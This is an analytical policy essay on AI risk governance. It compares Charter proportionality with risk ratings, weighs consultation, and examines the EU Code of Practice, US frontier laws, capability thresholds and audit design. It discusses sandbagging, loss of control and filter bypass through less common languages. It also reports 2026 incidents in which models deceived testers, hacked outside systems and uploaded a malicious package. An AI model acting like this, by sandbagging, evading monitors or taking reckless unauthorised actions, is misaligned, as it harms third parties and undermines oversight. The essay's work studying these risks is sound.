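Lawyers call any restriction of a right an interference, and many interferences are lawful. Under the Charter, an interference must have a basis in law, leave the essence of the right intact, and be necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim. If it fails this test, it is a violation. Mantelero's method instead rates the likelihood and severity of harm. The argument that such ratings are the wrong place to start has three steps:

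1. An interference is lawful only if it passes the Charter's test.
2. A rating of likelihood and severity can't show whether it passes.
3. The deployer must therefore apply the test before it rates anything.

The first step is right for the benefits agency, but less straightforward for a bank. The Charter mainly binds EU bodies, and member states when they apply EU law, so it usually applies to private lenders through legislation on matters such as data protection and equal treatment. Some rights, such as the right not to be tortured, allow no balancing.

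The second step also holds. Suppose the benefits agency wants its tool to read claimants' social media posts for signs of exaggeration. This would certainly interfere with the privacy of all 16,000 claimants, so there is no probability to estimate, and an assessor might rate the severity as low because each person loses little. But if the agency could detect exaggeration just as well from medical records, reading the posts is unnecessary and therefore unlawful, however low the rating. A high rating doesn't prove a violation either. Stopping payments to someone who no longer qualifies causes a severe and certain loss, but it can be lawful.

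The third step goes too far, because nobody can judge proportionality without knowing the likely effects. Suppose caseworkers without the tool take five months to decide a claim and wrongly refuse 300 people a year. With the tool, they take two months and wrongly refuse 380. The agency has to estimate both effects before it can decide whether faster decisions for everyone justify 80 more wrongful refusals a year.

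The agency may be able to avoid that choice by considering necessity. It could have caseworkers, instead of the tool, decide the claims of people with fluctuating conditions. If caseworkers wrongly refuse 3 per cent of those 3,000 people, there will be 90 wrongful refusals. The tool makes 210 errors among the other 7,000, which review reduces to 140. The total is 230 wrongful refusals, fewer than if the agency used the tool for everyone or for no one, and 70 per cent of eligible claimants still get a faster decision. An agency that only had to lower its risk rating from "very high" to "high" might have done no more than introduce a new training course for caseworkers.

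Defenders of ratings can reply that a deployer has only probabilities to work with, because it makes its assessment before anyone is harmed. But only errors are uncertain in this way, not effects that the designers intended, such as reading everyone's posts. Defenders can also argue that officials aren't judges, and FRA agrees that only courts can decide whether a violation has occurred. Still, a public agency has to act lawfully before any court rules, and it already judges necessity and proportionality in its data protection assessment.

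Their best argument is the text of Article 27, which requires the deployer to describe "specific risks of harm" and does not mention proportionality. But the Charter applies to the benefits agency whatever the template contains. FRA in effect combines the two approaches, because it wants assessors to consider the likelihood and severity of a violation and to reduce an interference until it is justified.

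If deployers rate likelihood and severity, they shouldn't multiply the ratings. On a scale from 1 to 4, a remote chance of losing one's whole income (1 × 4) would score the same as a near-certain minor annoyance (4 × 1), although nothing shows that "very high" is four times as bad as "low". Mantelero's method avoids this problem by using no numbers. It also doesn't average across rights, so good data security can't make up for lost benefits. But someone still has to decide which combinations count as "high", just as with the acceptability criteria for a product.

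The sensible order is to check the legal basis and necessity first, then estimate the harms, and judge proportionality last. *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* makes this order harder to follow because its section on necessity and proportionality is in the data protection half, while the half on fundamental rights consists of a scoping questionnaire and risk tables. An agency could conclude that processing medical records is proportionate and never consider whether the extra wrongful refusals are. The Commission could prevent this by adding a question on proportionality after the entry on harms.

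### Bringing in the people affected

Article 27 does not require deployers to consult anyone. *Recital 96*, a non-binding explanatory passage of the Act, suggests that deployers "could involve" representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations where appropriate. CECU objects to the lack of a binding duty to consult. *Proposing PaFRIA*, a preprint, sets out a participatory process that deployers could follow voluntarily.

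The argument for consulting affected people is that they know things the agency doesn't. For example, a woman with multiple sclerosis might see her doctor only when she is well enough to travel, so her records make her look healthier than she is. She could explain this to the agency, while caseworkers might take years to notice it.

FRA offers some evidence for this view. Besides its 38 interviews, it heard from 18 members of the public in focus groups and interviews. Parents worried that software for assessing children's reading would misunderstand dialects or stuttering. People who discussed a Spanish system for detecting false complaints to the police were most concerned about secrecy, and one pointed out that nobody can complain about a system they don't know exists. The system's deployers had said little about this concern. But 18 people is a very small sample, and they were talking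 to researchers rather than taking part in a deployer's assessment. Their comments suggest that consultation can uncover risks, but not that deployers will change their plans as a result.

Consultation also costs money. Suppose the benefits agency spends €30,000 on meetings with claimants, including payments to those who attend, accessible rooms, transport and interpreters. That is less than €2 for each of its 16,000 yearly claims. For a small authority with 150 claims a year, the same programme would cost €200 per claim. Small authorities could share the cost, since Article 27 lets deployers rely on earlier assessments in similar cases. But a shared consultation would miss local problems such as a shortage of caseworkers.

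Even with enough money, the most seriously ill claimants may be unable to attend meetings, and others may fear that criticism will harm their claims. Disability organisations can speak for both groups, but they may know little about people who have never joined one. An agency may also hold meetings merely to defend a decision it has already made. This would be harder if it had to publish claimants' proposals and its reasons for rejecting any of them.

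A binding duty to consult seems justified for large public agencies, where the cost per claim is low and people can't take their claims elsewhere. It would be harder to justify for every small deployer until there is better evidence that consultation changes decisions. Consultation is also more useful before the agency signs the contract, because afterwards it can still improve its letters and complaints line but will find it much harder to change the tool.

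## Assessing catastrophic risk from the most capable models

A benefits agency knows what its tool is for, who will use it and roughly how many claims it will process, but the developer of a frontier model knows much less about how its model will be used. Customers may use the same model to write school reports, repair software or plan laboratory work, and a few will try to commit crimes with it. The procedure in Article 9 starts from an intended purpose, which a general model doesn't have, so its developer has to start from the possible harms and work back to the capabilities the model would need to cause them.

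The worst of these harms would be very large and, hopefully, very rare, so the developer can't count them the way the provider of a hiring tool counts wrongly rejected applicants.

Developers also discover many of a model's abilities only by testing it. An engineer decides how much weight a lift will carry, but a model can become able to break into a bank's computers without anyone choosing that, because the ability can come with general skill at programming. Testers may find this ability weeks after training ends, or miss it.

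### Systemic risk and catastrophic risk

The AI Act calls the dangers of the most capable general models "systemic risk". The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the Code of Practice for general-purpose models, explains what makes a risk systemic. It must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and have a significant impact on the EU market, and that impact must be able to spread at scale through the products that other companies build on the model. Companies that sign the Code must always assess four such risks:

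- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions

They must also look for other systemic risks, for example to public health or fundamental rights.

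The three American state laws use a narrower term, "catastrophic risk". The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* define it in almost the same words. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must also do one of the following:

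- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evade the control of its developer or user

The words "single incident" can exclude a series of smaller attacks. Suppose a developer foresees that its model, acting alone, might attack hospital computers ten times, and that each attack would kill or seriously injure 40 people and cause $700 million of damage. Each attack would fall below both thresholds. The law may also exclude attacks in which criminals direct the model at every step, because people are supervising it, whereas the EU's category of cyber offence covers models that make attacks easier for criminals. A model that misleads millions of voters probably would not meet the American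 definition either, although manipulation is one of the EU's four risks.

Neither definition includes a probability, so a developer that expects one catastrophe in a thousand years has to decide for itself whether that risk is "material".

### From scenario to test

The Code is voluntary, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that companies may show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act. But the Act's duties bind them whether or not they sign the Code, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information and access to models, and to order recalls. The independent experts who led the chapter's drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would fall under these duties. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested in 2025 that the chapter might shape what other countries expect of frontier developers.

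A company that signs must first write a safety framework that states how it will assess systemic risks, how it will decide whether they are acceptable, which safeguards it will add as its models become more capable, and who is responsible. The company must also estimate when it will have a model more dangerous than any it has now. It must approve the framework at least two weeks before releasing the model and review it at least once a year.

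The company then identifies the risks of a particular model and develops scenarios for each one. Suppose one scenario is that a criminal gang with few skilled programmers uses the model to break into an electricity company and cut off a region's power in January. Risk modelling breaks this scenario into steps. The company might estimate that:

- 20 gangs a year would try this
- 1 in 10 of them would get past the model's safeguards
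- 1 in 20 of those would then manage to break in with the model's help
- 1 in 100 break-ins would cause a blackout that killed more than 50 people

The expected rate is 20 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.001, or one such blackout in a thousand years. But the company has no record of past cases to base these figures on. If each of the three fractions could be too low or too high by a factor of three, the true rate could be anywhere from once in 37 years to once in 27,000 years. The calculation can still help compare precautions, since halving the share of gangs that get past the safeguards would halve the risk whatever the other numbers are. But it is a poor basis for declaring the risk acceptable. The European Commission also accepts estimates in words, such as "moderate", which avoid false precision but are hard for anyone else to check.

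Model evaluation tests some of these guesses. Testers must try to draw out everything the model can do, which developers call elicitation. A model that fails to break into a simulated network with one attempt and no tools may succeed with a hundred attempts and ordinary hacking software. Testers must therefore match the skill of the people in the scenario. They also need suitable access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, because a model may be able to do a task it refuses. They must also guard against "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. The Code suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations.

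Independent outside evaluators must also test the model unless the company has searched and found nobody qualified, or the model is "similarly safe" to a reference model, which means, among other things, that it scores no higher on relevant tests. The second exception saves companies from repeating the whole process for every small variant. However, the reference model may be one that was on the market before the Code appeared and never went through the full process, provided that the company knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

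### Capability thresholds and safety margins

Nobody can estimate the probability of a catastrophe well, so developers mostly rely on capability thresholds instead. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer commits to act, for instance by adding safeguards or delaying release. The Code calls these levels "systemic risk tiers". They must be measurable and defined by what the model can do, though a company may add other measures, such as risk estimates. At least one tier must be beyond the model's present abilities, so that the company always has another threshold to watch for.

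A template by METR, a non-profit group that evaluates AI models, bases the tier for cyber offence on how sophisticated an attack the model can carry out on its own. Under the template, a model that reaches the tier poses an unacceptable risk unless the company has adequate safeguards. Tiers therefore usually set conditions for releasing a model rather than prohibiting its release.

Suppose the company sets its tier at breaking into half of 100 simulated corporate networks, and the model breaks into 38. The Code requires a safety margin that allows for weaknesses in the tests, later improvements in the model and failures of the safeguards. If outsiders with better tools scored 8 points higher with the previous model than the company's own testers did, and the company expects a planned software upgrade to add 6 points, it should add both to the 38. That gives 52, so it has to treat the model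 as having reached the tier. Chance also matters, because a model that breaks into 38 of 100 networks could have a true success rate anywhere from about 29 to 48 per cent.

The Code requires an "appropriate" margin but doesn't specify a number. A company that ignored the 8 points would get 44 and could release the model without further safeguards. Because the company chooses both the tier and the margin, outsiders need to see how it made each choice.

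AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* argues that tiers are valuable mainly because they require companies to decide in advance which abilities would be unacceptable, when they might otherwise use their discretion around the time of release. The provider of a hiring tool should set its criteria before seeing any test results for the same reason. Companies may still revise their frameworks, but the Code requires a log of what changed and why, and the state laws require large developers to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. A company that raises a threshold shortly before its next model would have crossed it will therefore at least leave a record of the change.

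### Three ways to argue that a model is safe

A developer can argue that a model lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would prevent it from causing one, or that it would not try to, and each argument needs different evidence.

A developer can argue that a model poses little catastrophic risk because it lacks the ability to cause serious harm. For example, if the model can't break into a well-defended network even with good tools and many attempts, the developer need not worry much about its motives or who is using it. This is the simplest argument to check, but a model that fails a test may still have the ability, because the testers may have prompted it poorly. New tools or further training can also give a model an ability it lacked when it was tested, so the developer has to test it again after such changes.

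**Safeguards would stop it.** A developer whose model has a dangerous ability can filter requests, close the accounts of suspicious users and keep the model away from systems it could damage. If a filter blocks 99 per cent of requests for help with a cyberattack, and each attempt is independent, someone who makes 200 attempts has an 87 per cent chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.99^200). If the company closes the account after three blocked requests, the chance falls to about 3 per cent per account. A gang with 67 accounts would still have about an 87 per cent chance, so the company also has to make new accounts hard to obtain.

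A filter offers no protection if a thief copies the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and runs them elsewhere. The European Commission therefore expects security that can withstand, among others, a group comparable to ten experienced hackers with several months and up to €1 million to spend, though a foreign intelligence service could spend far more.

Safeguards can also protect against the model itself. A developer might run an AI agent in a sealed environment, have a second model monitor its actions and require a person to approve risky ones. Testers then have to assume that the agent will try to escape these controls, and check whether it could succeed.

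**It would not try.** The developer claims that the model is able to cause catastrophic harm, and perhaps has the opportunity, but is not inclined to. The evidence might come from how it behaves in thousands of test tasks, including some that tempt it to lie or exceed its instructions. This argument would be the most useful of the three if it worked, because a trustworthy model could safely do work that nobody has time to supervise. It is also the hardest to prove, because a model that recognises tests may behave well only during them.

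The third argument also fails to address misuse, in which a person is trying to cause harm. A model's refusal to help a criminal is a safeguard, and testers should attack it as they would attack a filter.

Developers have relied heavily on the first argument, which weakens as models become more capable. When METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report in October 2026, its best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. The case for releasing future models will depend more on safeguards and on the models' own inclinations. The Code allows tiers to take these inclinations into account but doesn't require it, so a framework could satisfy the rule on tiers while hardly mentioning them, even though they will matter most for the next generation of models.

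### The model report and the people responsible

Under the Code, a company may go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. Its model report to the AI Office must justify this conclusion, describe the safety margins, and state the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The report must also give the evaluation results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and compare the risks with and without safeguards.

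One of the best ideas in the Code is that companies must state when their justification would fail. If a company writes that its conclusion depends on the filter blocking 99 per cent of harmful requests, and researchers later show that it blocks only 80 per cent, the company has already conceded that it must reassess the model.

The AI Office does not approve the model. The company must give it access to the report by the time of release, but a company acting in good faith may send the full report up to 15 working days later if it provides an interim version at once. Officials may therefore start reading the full report when millions of people are already using the model. The public gets a summary only to the extent that publishing it is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

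The Code also requires companies to divide four responsibilities among their staff and directors:

| Responsibility | What it involves | A suitable holder |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company assesses and reduces risk | A committee of the board |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and responding to serious incidents | The head of research or of product |
| Support and monitoring | Carrying out risk assessments and checking how the owners manage risk | A chief risk officer |
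| Assurance | Telling the board whether the whole process is adequate | The head of internal audit |

The division resembles the one Australian banks use. Under the arrangement in the table, the chief risk officer may not also run research or product development, because someone whose success depends on a launch is badly placed to judge whether it should go ahead. The separation is incomplete, since the risk officer and the people who run research and product development may still answer to the same chief executive. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal study of these duties, finds that the allocation of responsibilities needs more clarification than the duties on resources and risk culture, and gives companies a detailed checklist.

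### The three state laws

The laws of California, New York and Illinois have much the same structure. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework that covers ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, cybersecurity and risks from internal use. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. New York's governor signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 and the amended version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) contains some of the later parts of California's law.

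| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework required from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| What the framework describes | How the developer "approaches" the ten topics | "In detail" how it "handles" them | How it "approaches" them |
| Summaries of risks from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Every three months, or on another schedule that the state office accepts | Every three months, or on another schedule that the state agency accepts |
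| Reports of critical safety incidents | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one occurred | Within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one occurred |
| Incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency and the attorney general |
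| First yearly state report on incidents | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From 2028 |

California's legislators had planned to require audits from 2030, but dropped them to meet opponents' concerns, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

All three laws require a large developer to comply with its own framework but let the developer decide how demanding that framework is. Suppose a company's framework says that managers will "carefully consider" test results before each release. The company could carefully consider alarming results, release the model anyway and still comply. Under the Code, the same company would have to determine that the risks were acceptable and justify this to the AI Office, but it would still apply its own criteria.

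New York can impose penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and Morrison Foerster gives the same figures for Illinois. The higher penalty is about 0.6 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company covered, which takes in just over $500 million, and a negligible share for the largest.

Supporters can answer that these laws are mainly about disclosure. Legislators don't know which thresholds are right, and published frameworks let researchers, customers and journalists compare what companies promise. A ban on materially false or misleading statements makes those promises riskier to break. This is a fair defence of the laws as a first step, but it depends on companies writing frameworks specific enough for outsiders to notice violations. Of the three laws, only New York's pushes companies to do so, by requiring detail.

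### Two cases from 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model does what people intend (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. In the terms used above, OpenAI could not show that the model would not try to cause harm.

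A test result can therefore stop a release, even at a company with strong commercial reasons to go ahead. The case is weaker evidence that the arrangement is reliable, because OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and made the decision. Outsiders can't tell how badly the model failed or whether a slightly better result would have been enough. The delay may also have done relatively little commercial harm, since a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. A failed test would reveal more if the company had no successor model due for another year. OpenAI has since said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

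In the other case, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude models had broken into real outside systems on four occasions during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it did not find that they had tried to conceal their actions. Separately, OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

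In November the Commission asked both companies for more information, according to a report by the news outlet Rapporteur summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

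The question about changed risk assessments is the most useful, because incidents test the reasoning behind earlier decisions. Under the Code, a company must update its model report if it has reason to believe that an incident has materially undermined its case for the model. Officials can therefore compare the reports from before and after the incident. If a company had argued that its test environments were sealed, they can ask how much of that argument still holds.

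These questions still rely on the companies' own answers. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups complain that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results, and to follow up its questions with evaluations, fines or removal from the market if necessary. They are right that a request for information is useful only if the Commission can recognise a poor answer. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter made a related point in 2025, when they called for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff.

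The three state laws and the Code also differ in which incidents they cover. Under the state laws, a break-in that injures nobody is a critical safety incident only if the harm is catastrophic in scale, or if the model deceived its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. The four Anthropic cases probably meet neither condition. The Code requires developers to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two, and deaths within ten. The state definitions are too narrow for a regulator trying to learn from near misses.

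### Models used only inside the company

The test incidents did not depend on customers having access to the models, yet most of the duties described so far take effect when a company releases a model. This timing suits a lift, which can't injure anyone until someone installs it, but a frontier model can be dangerous before release. Staff may give an unreleased model access to the company's code, computing clusters and the internet, and may let it make some research decisions. It may also have fewer safeguards than the version customers receive. If it plants a flaw in the software that trains its successor, the successor may pass its own assessment and be released with the flaw.

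GPT-6.1 Astra shows the gap in the rules. If a company decides not to release a model, it never has to publish a transparency report on it, because making a model available to its own staff isn't "deployment" under the state laws. Deciding not to release a model also leaves open whether staff may keep using it.

In all three states, a company's framework must cover internal use of its models, including the risk that a model will get around oversight. The framework must also describe how the company reviews its assessments before it uses a model "extensively" inside the company. Large developers send the state summaries of any assessment they make of these risks. But the laws don't define "extensively" or specify how thorough an assessment must be, and the summaries are confidential, so researchers can't compare different companies' summaries.

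The Code goes further on paper. It covers a model's whole life, including development before release, and its rule against going ahead with unacceptable risks also applies to the company's own use of the model. Companies must run lighter tests at points they choose, such as after a certain amount of training. The full assessment and the model report, however, are due before a model goes on the market. It is doubtful whether the AI Act gives the Commission much power over a model that never goes on the European market. Officials may learn something about such a model indirectly, since the report on a released model must describe how the company uses it to develop or evaluate other models, and what the company plans for the next six months.

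There are good reasons to concentrate on release. Release exposes a model to millions of people, some of them hostile, and a company that publishes a model's weights can't take them back. Developers also train many experimental versions, most of which they soon discard, and a full assessment of each would use up the time of the few people qualified to do it.

A better trigger for assessing internal models would be the access the company gives them. A version that answers questions from six researchers on an isolated computer needs little more than the lighter tests. The developer could complete the full assessment and send the results to the authority in confidence before giving a model write access to the company's main code, control over large amounts of computing power or an open connection to the internet. This would add few assessments, because most experimental versions never receive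 such access, and the company would just assess earlier the models it intends to release anyway. The authority would have to rely on the company to report when it granted the access, unless someone independent could inspect the company's records.

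## What an audit checks and who may carry it out

An authority that doesn't want to rely on a company's own account can require an audit. Auditors may check whether the required documents exist, whether the company follows its own procedure, whether the conclusions of its risk assessment are sound, or whether the system behaves as the company claims. A company can pass the first two checks and fail the others.

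Suppose a frontier developer promises in its safety framework to test each model on 100 simulated corporate networks before release, and to add safeguards if the model breaks into 50 or more. It also promises that a filter will block 99 per cent of requests for help with cyberattacks. The developer reports that its new model broke into 31 networks, and releases the model.

| Question | What the auditor finds | Result |
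|---|---|---|
| Do the required documents exist? | The framework, test plan, results and signed release decision are all on file | Pass |
| Did the company follow its procedure? | Testers used all 100 networks, and the chief risk officer signed before the release | Pass |
| Are the conclusions sound? | The model had one attempt at each network and no ordinary hacking software, so the score of 31 says little about what a skilled gang could do with it | Fail |
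| Does the system behave as claimed? | The auditor translates 1,000 harmful requests into less common languages, and the filter blocks 910 of them | Fail |

If attempts are independent, someone who makes 20 of them in those languages has an 85 per cent chance of getting at least one past the filter, compared with 18 per cent if the filter blocked as large a share as the company claims. The auditor could find the flaw in the test plan by reading the plan, but had to use the filter to find that it let these attempts through.

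### What the main arrangements check

Article 43 of the AI Act governs conformity assessment. The provider of a hiring tool uses "internal control", in which its own staff check its quality management system and technical file against the Act, and the provider then declares that the tool conforms. In principle this covers all four questions, because the Act requires accuracy and acceptable residual risk as well as paperwork, but the provider is checking its own work.

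If the provider of a biometric system has not applied harmonised standards, it must go to a notified body, an outside organisation approved by a national authority. Under the Act's Annex VII, the notified body examines the quality management system and the technical file. If the provider's tests don't satisfy the notified body, it carries out its own. It can also access the trained model, but only after other ways of checking have failed.

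A company can also pay a certification body to confirm that it meets ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI within an organisation. The certifier would mainly check procedure, such as whether the developer in the example has a process for assessing risk, has made someone responsible for it and reviews it regularly. The developer could well get its certificate, because the certificate covers how it manages AI and not the strength of any particular filter. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, specifies who may issue these certificates and requires certifiers to be impartial.

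From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the main section of the state's law. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. Because the law requires developers to publish a framework and follow it, the audit mostly checks documents and procedure.

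The same section bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which may let an auditor look beyond the paperwork. If a developer claims publicly that its filter blocks 99 per cent of harmful requests, an auditor can hardly judge that claim without testing the filter. However, the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith, and an auditor who wants to please the client can review only the paperwork.

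The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would create two separate checks based on a company's revenue and AI development spending over the previous three years. A company with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending would need a yearly audit of whether it follows its framework, much as in Illinois. A company with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending would also have to hire a federally licensed "independent verification organization". This verifier would judge whether the company's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are adequate, including for models the company uses only internally.

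At least every six months, the verifier would send a report to the Department of Commerce and the company at the same time. The company would have 14 days to say how it will correct any problems, and the verifier would have another seven days to say whether the corrections are enough. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model's development or use.

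The bill's prospects are uncertain. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with five cosponsors from both parties. It draws on a broader bill, the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). As of September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed only its introduction and its referral to two House committees. None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by that month (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). If the bill hasn't passed when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, it will lapse (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). Democrats will then control both chambers, but it is unclear what form their work on AI will take (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).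 Three of the bill's six sponsors are Democrats, so someone may well reintroduce it.

The sponsors of a bipartisan bill on advanced AI want uniform national rules instead of rules that differ by state, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). According to Davis Wright Tremaine, Illinois would let developers comply with a federal law instead of its own only if the federal law required audits at least as rigorous.

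Two developers have voluntarily given outside assessors access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of employees, and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

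Embedded assessors are well placed to examine conclusions and behaviour, because they can question a test plan before the company uses it. However, the company can ask them to leave, which a bank can't do with its examiner, so the comparison with bank examiners is inexact.

| Arrangement | What it mainly checks | Who chooses the auditor | What the auditor can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal control (Article 43) | All four things, in principle | The provider uses its own staff | Everything the provider has |
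| Notified body (Article 43) | Documents and procedure, and the system if doubts remain | Usually the provider | The technical file, and the model as a last resort |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Procedure | The company | Evidence about how the company manages AI |
| Illinois audit | Documents and procedure | The developer | "Materials" reasonably necessary for the audit |
| FRONTIER Act verifier | Conclusions and safeguards | The developer, from licensed organisations | Materials, records, staff and systems |
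| Embedded assessors | Whatever the agreement covers | The developer | An agreed scope at OpenAI, employee-like access for METR at Anthropic |

### Who chooses, who pays and who redacts

A company that chooses its own auditor can replace a strict one with a lenient one. To limit this risk, Illinois prohibits developers and auditors from having a financial interest in each other, such as shares. It also prohibits fees that depend on the audit's results, such as a bonus for a clean report.

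An auditor that earns $8 million of its $10 million income from one developer would lose 80 per cent of its income if that client left. The rule may still allow this, because the fee doesn't depend on a particular result and it isn't clear that a large fee is a "financial interest", a term the law doesn't define. The rule also applies only to the two organisations, not their staff. If the lead auditor used to work for the developer, the report has to disclose any conflict of interest, but the law doesn't disqualify the auditor.

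Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier would also need a government licence. To get one, it would have to demonstrate its independence from the AI industry and submit a plan of its methods. It could lose the licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to act on its advice. This exception would give verifiers a reason to put unwelcome findings in writing.

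Victims of a catastrophe, however, could sue a licensed verifier only for death or serious injury that it caused through wilful misconduct. The argument for this immunity is that few firms would verify a model if one mistake could cost them a billion dollars, but the immunity could also leave a careless verifier with little to fear except losing its licence. Licensing officials would therefore need to be good at recognising careless work.

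A government could instead assign auditors and pay them from a levy on developers, so that a developer couldn't dismiss a strict auditor. From January 2027 Illinois will charge large developers a share of the cost of running its law, and it could collect audit fees the same way. The state would need enough expertise to choose auditors well. Developers would worry about giving secrets to a firm they hadn't picked, but confidentiality rules can deal with much of that worry.

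Whoever redacts an audit report also has considerable power over the audit. In Illinois the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. It may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify what it removes. The state, too, is entitled only to a redacted copy. If the auditor finds that the filter fails in certain languages, the developer has a good reason not to tell the public which ones, but that reason hardly applies to the officials who enforce the law.

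The FRONTIER Act handles this better. Officials could obtain a verifier's full report and supporting materials, and could ask for a review of any redaction in the public version that seemed too broad. The department would have 30 days to decide. Companies do have legitimate secrets to protect. According to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, amendments to the Illinois bill on auditors' qualifications, the content of audits and proprietary information addressed concerns from Anthropic, among others. But an auditor, a company and a regulator can keep information confidential among themselves without the company deciding what the regulator may read.

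### Documents, staff, the model and its internals

Each kind of access would reveal something different about the developer in the example. The documents show that the model had only one attempt at each network. A tester might explain in an interview that the team left out the hacking software because it took a week to set up. With access to the model, the auditor could repeat the test with that software and ten attempts per network, and might find that the model breaks into 58 networks instead of 31. Access to the model's internals might reveal signs that it had recognised the test and held back.

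The Illinois law gives auditors access to necessary "materials", including unredacted versions of published documents, but doesn't mention staff or systems. An auditor and a developer could therefore disagree about whether the auditor has a right to conduct interviews and tests. The developer may also restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read files on the developer's premises. Both audits in the FRONTIER Act would expressly include access to staff and systems. A verifier would also have to report any material limits on its access, so that readers could tell whether those limits might explain why it found no problem.

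### Grading audits on three scales

Even full access doesn't help if the evidence is false or the auditor has the same blind spots as the system. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence*, therefore propose replacing the label "independent" with three grades, each from 0 to 3. They designed the method for audits of AI agents and for audits that AI agents help carry out. They use "substrate" to mean the technical parts a system depends on, including its underlying model, safeguards, software tools and hosting.

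| Grade | Who audits | What the auditor's AI shares with the system | What the evidence is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators | The same model, safeguards, tools and hosting | The system's own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation | A different version of the model, with some shared technology | Logs that the provider controls |
| 2 | An outside organisation that the company pays | At most a shared cloud service | Signed logs that nobody can later alter without an outside witness noticing |
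| 3 | A body that a third party appoints and pays | No trained component | Records from protected hardware that proves which code ran |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three, because an attacker who wants a false clean report needs to exploit only one weakness. A regulator's auditor would score 0 if it used the same model as the system under audit and relied on that system's reports about itself.

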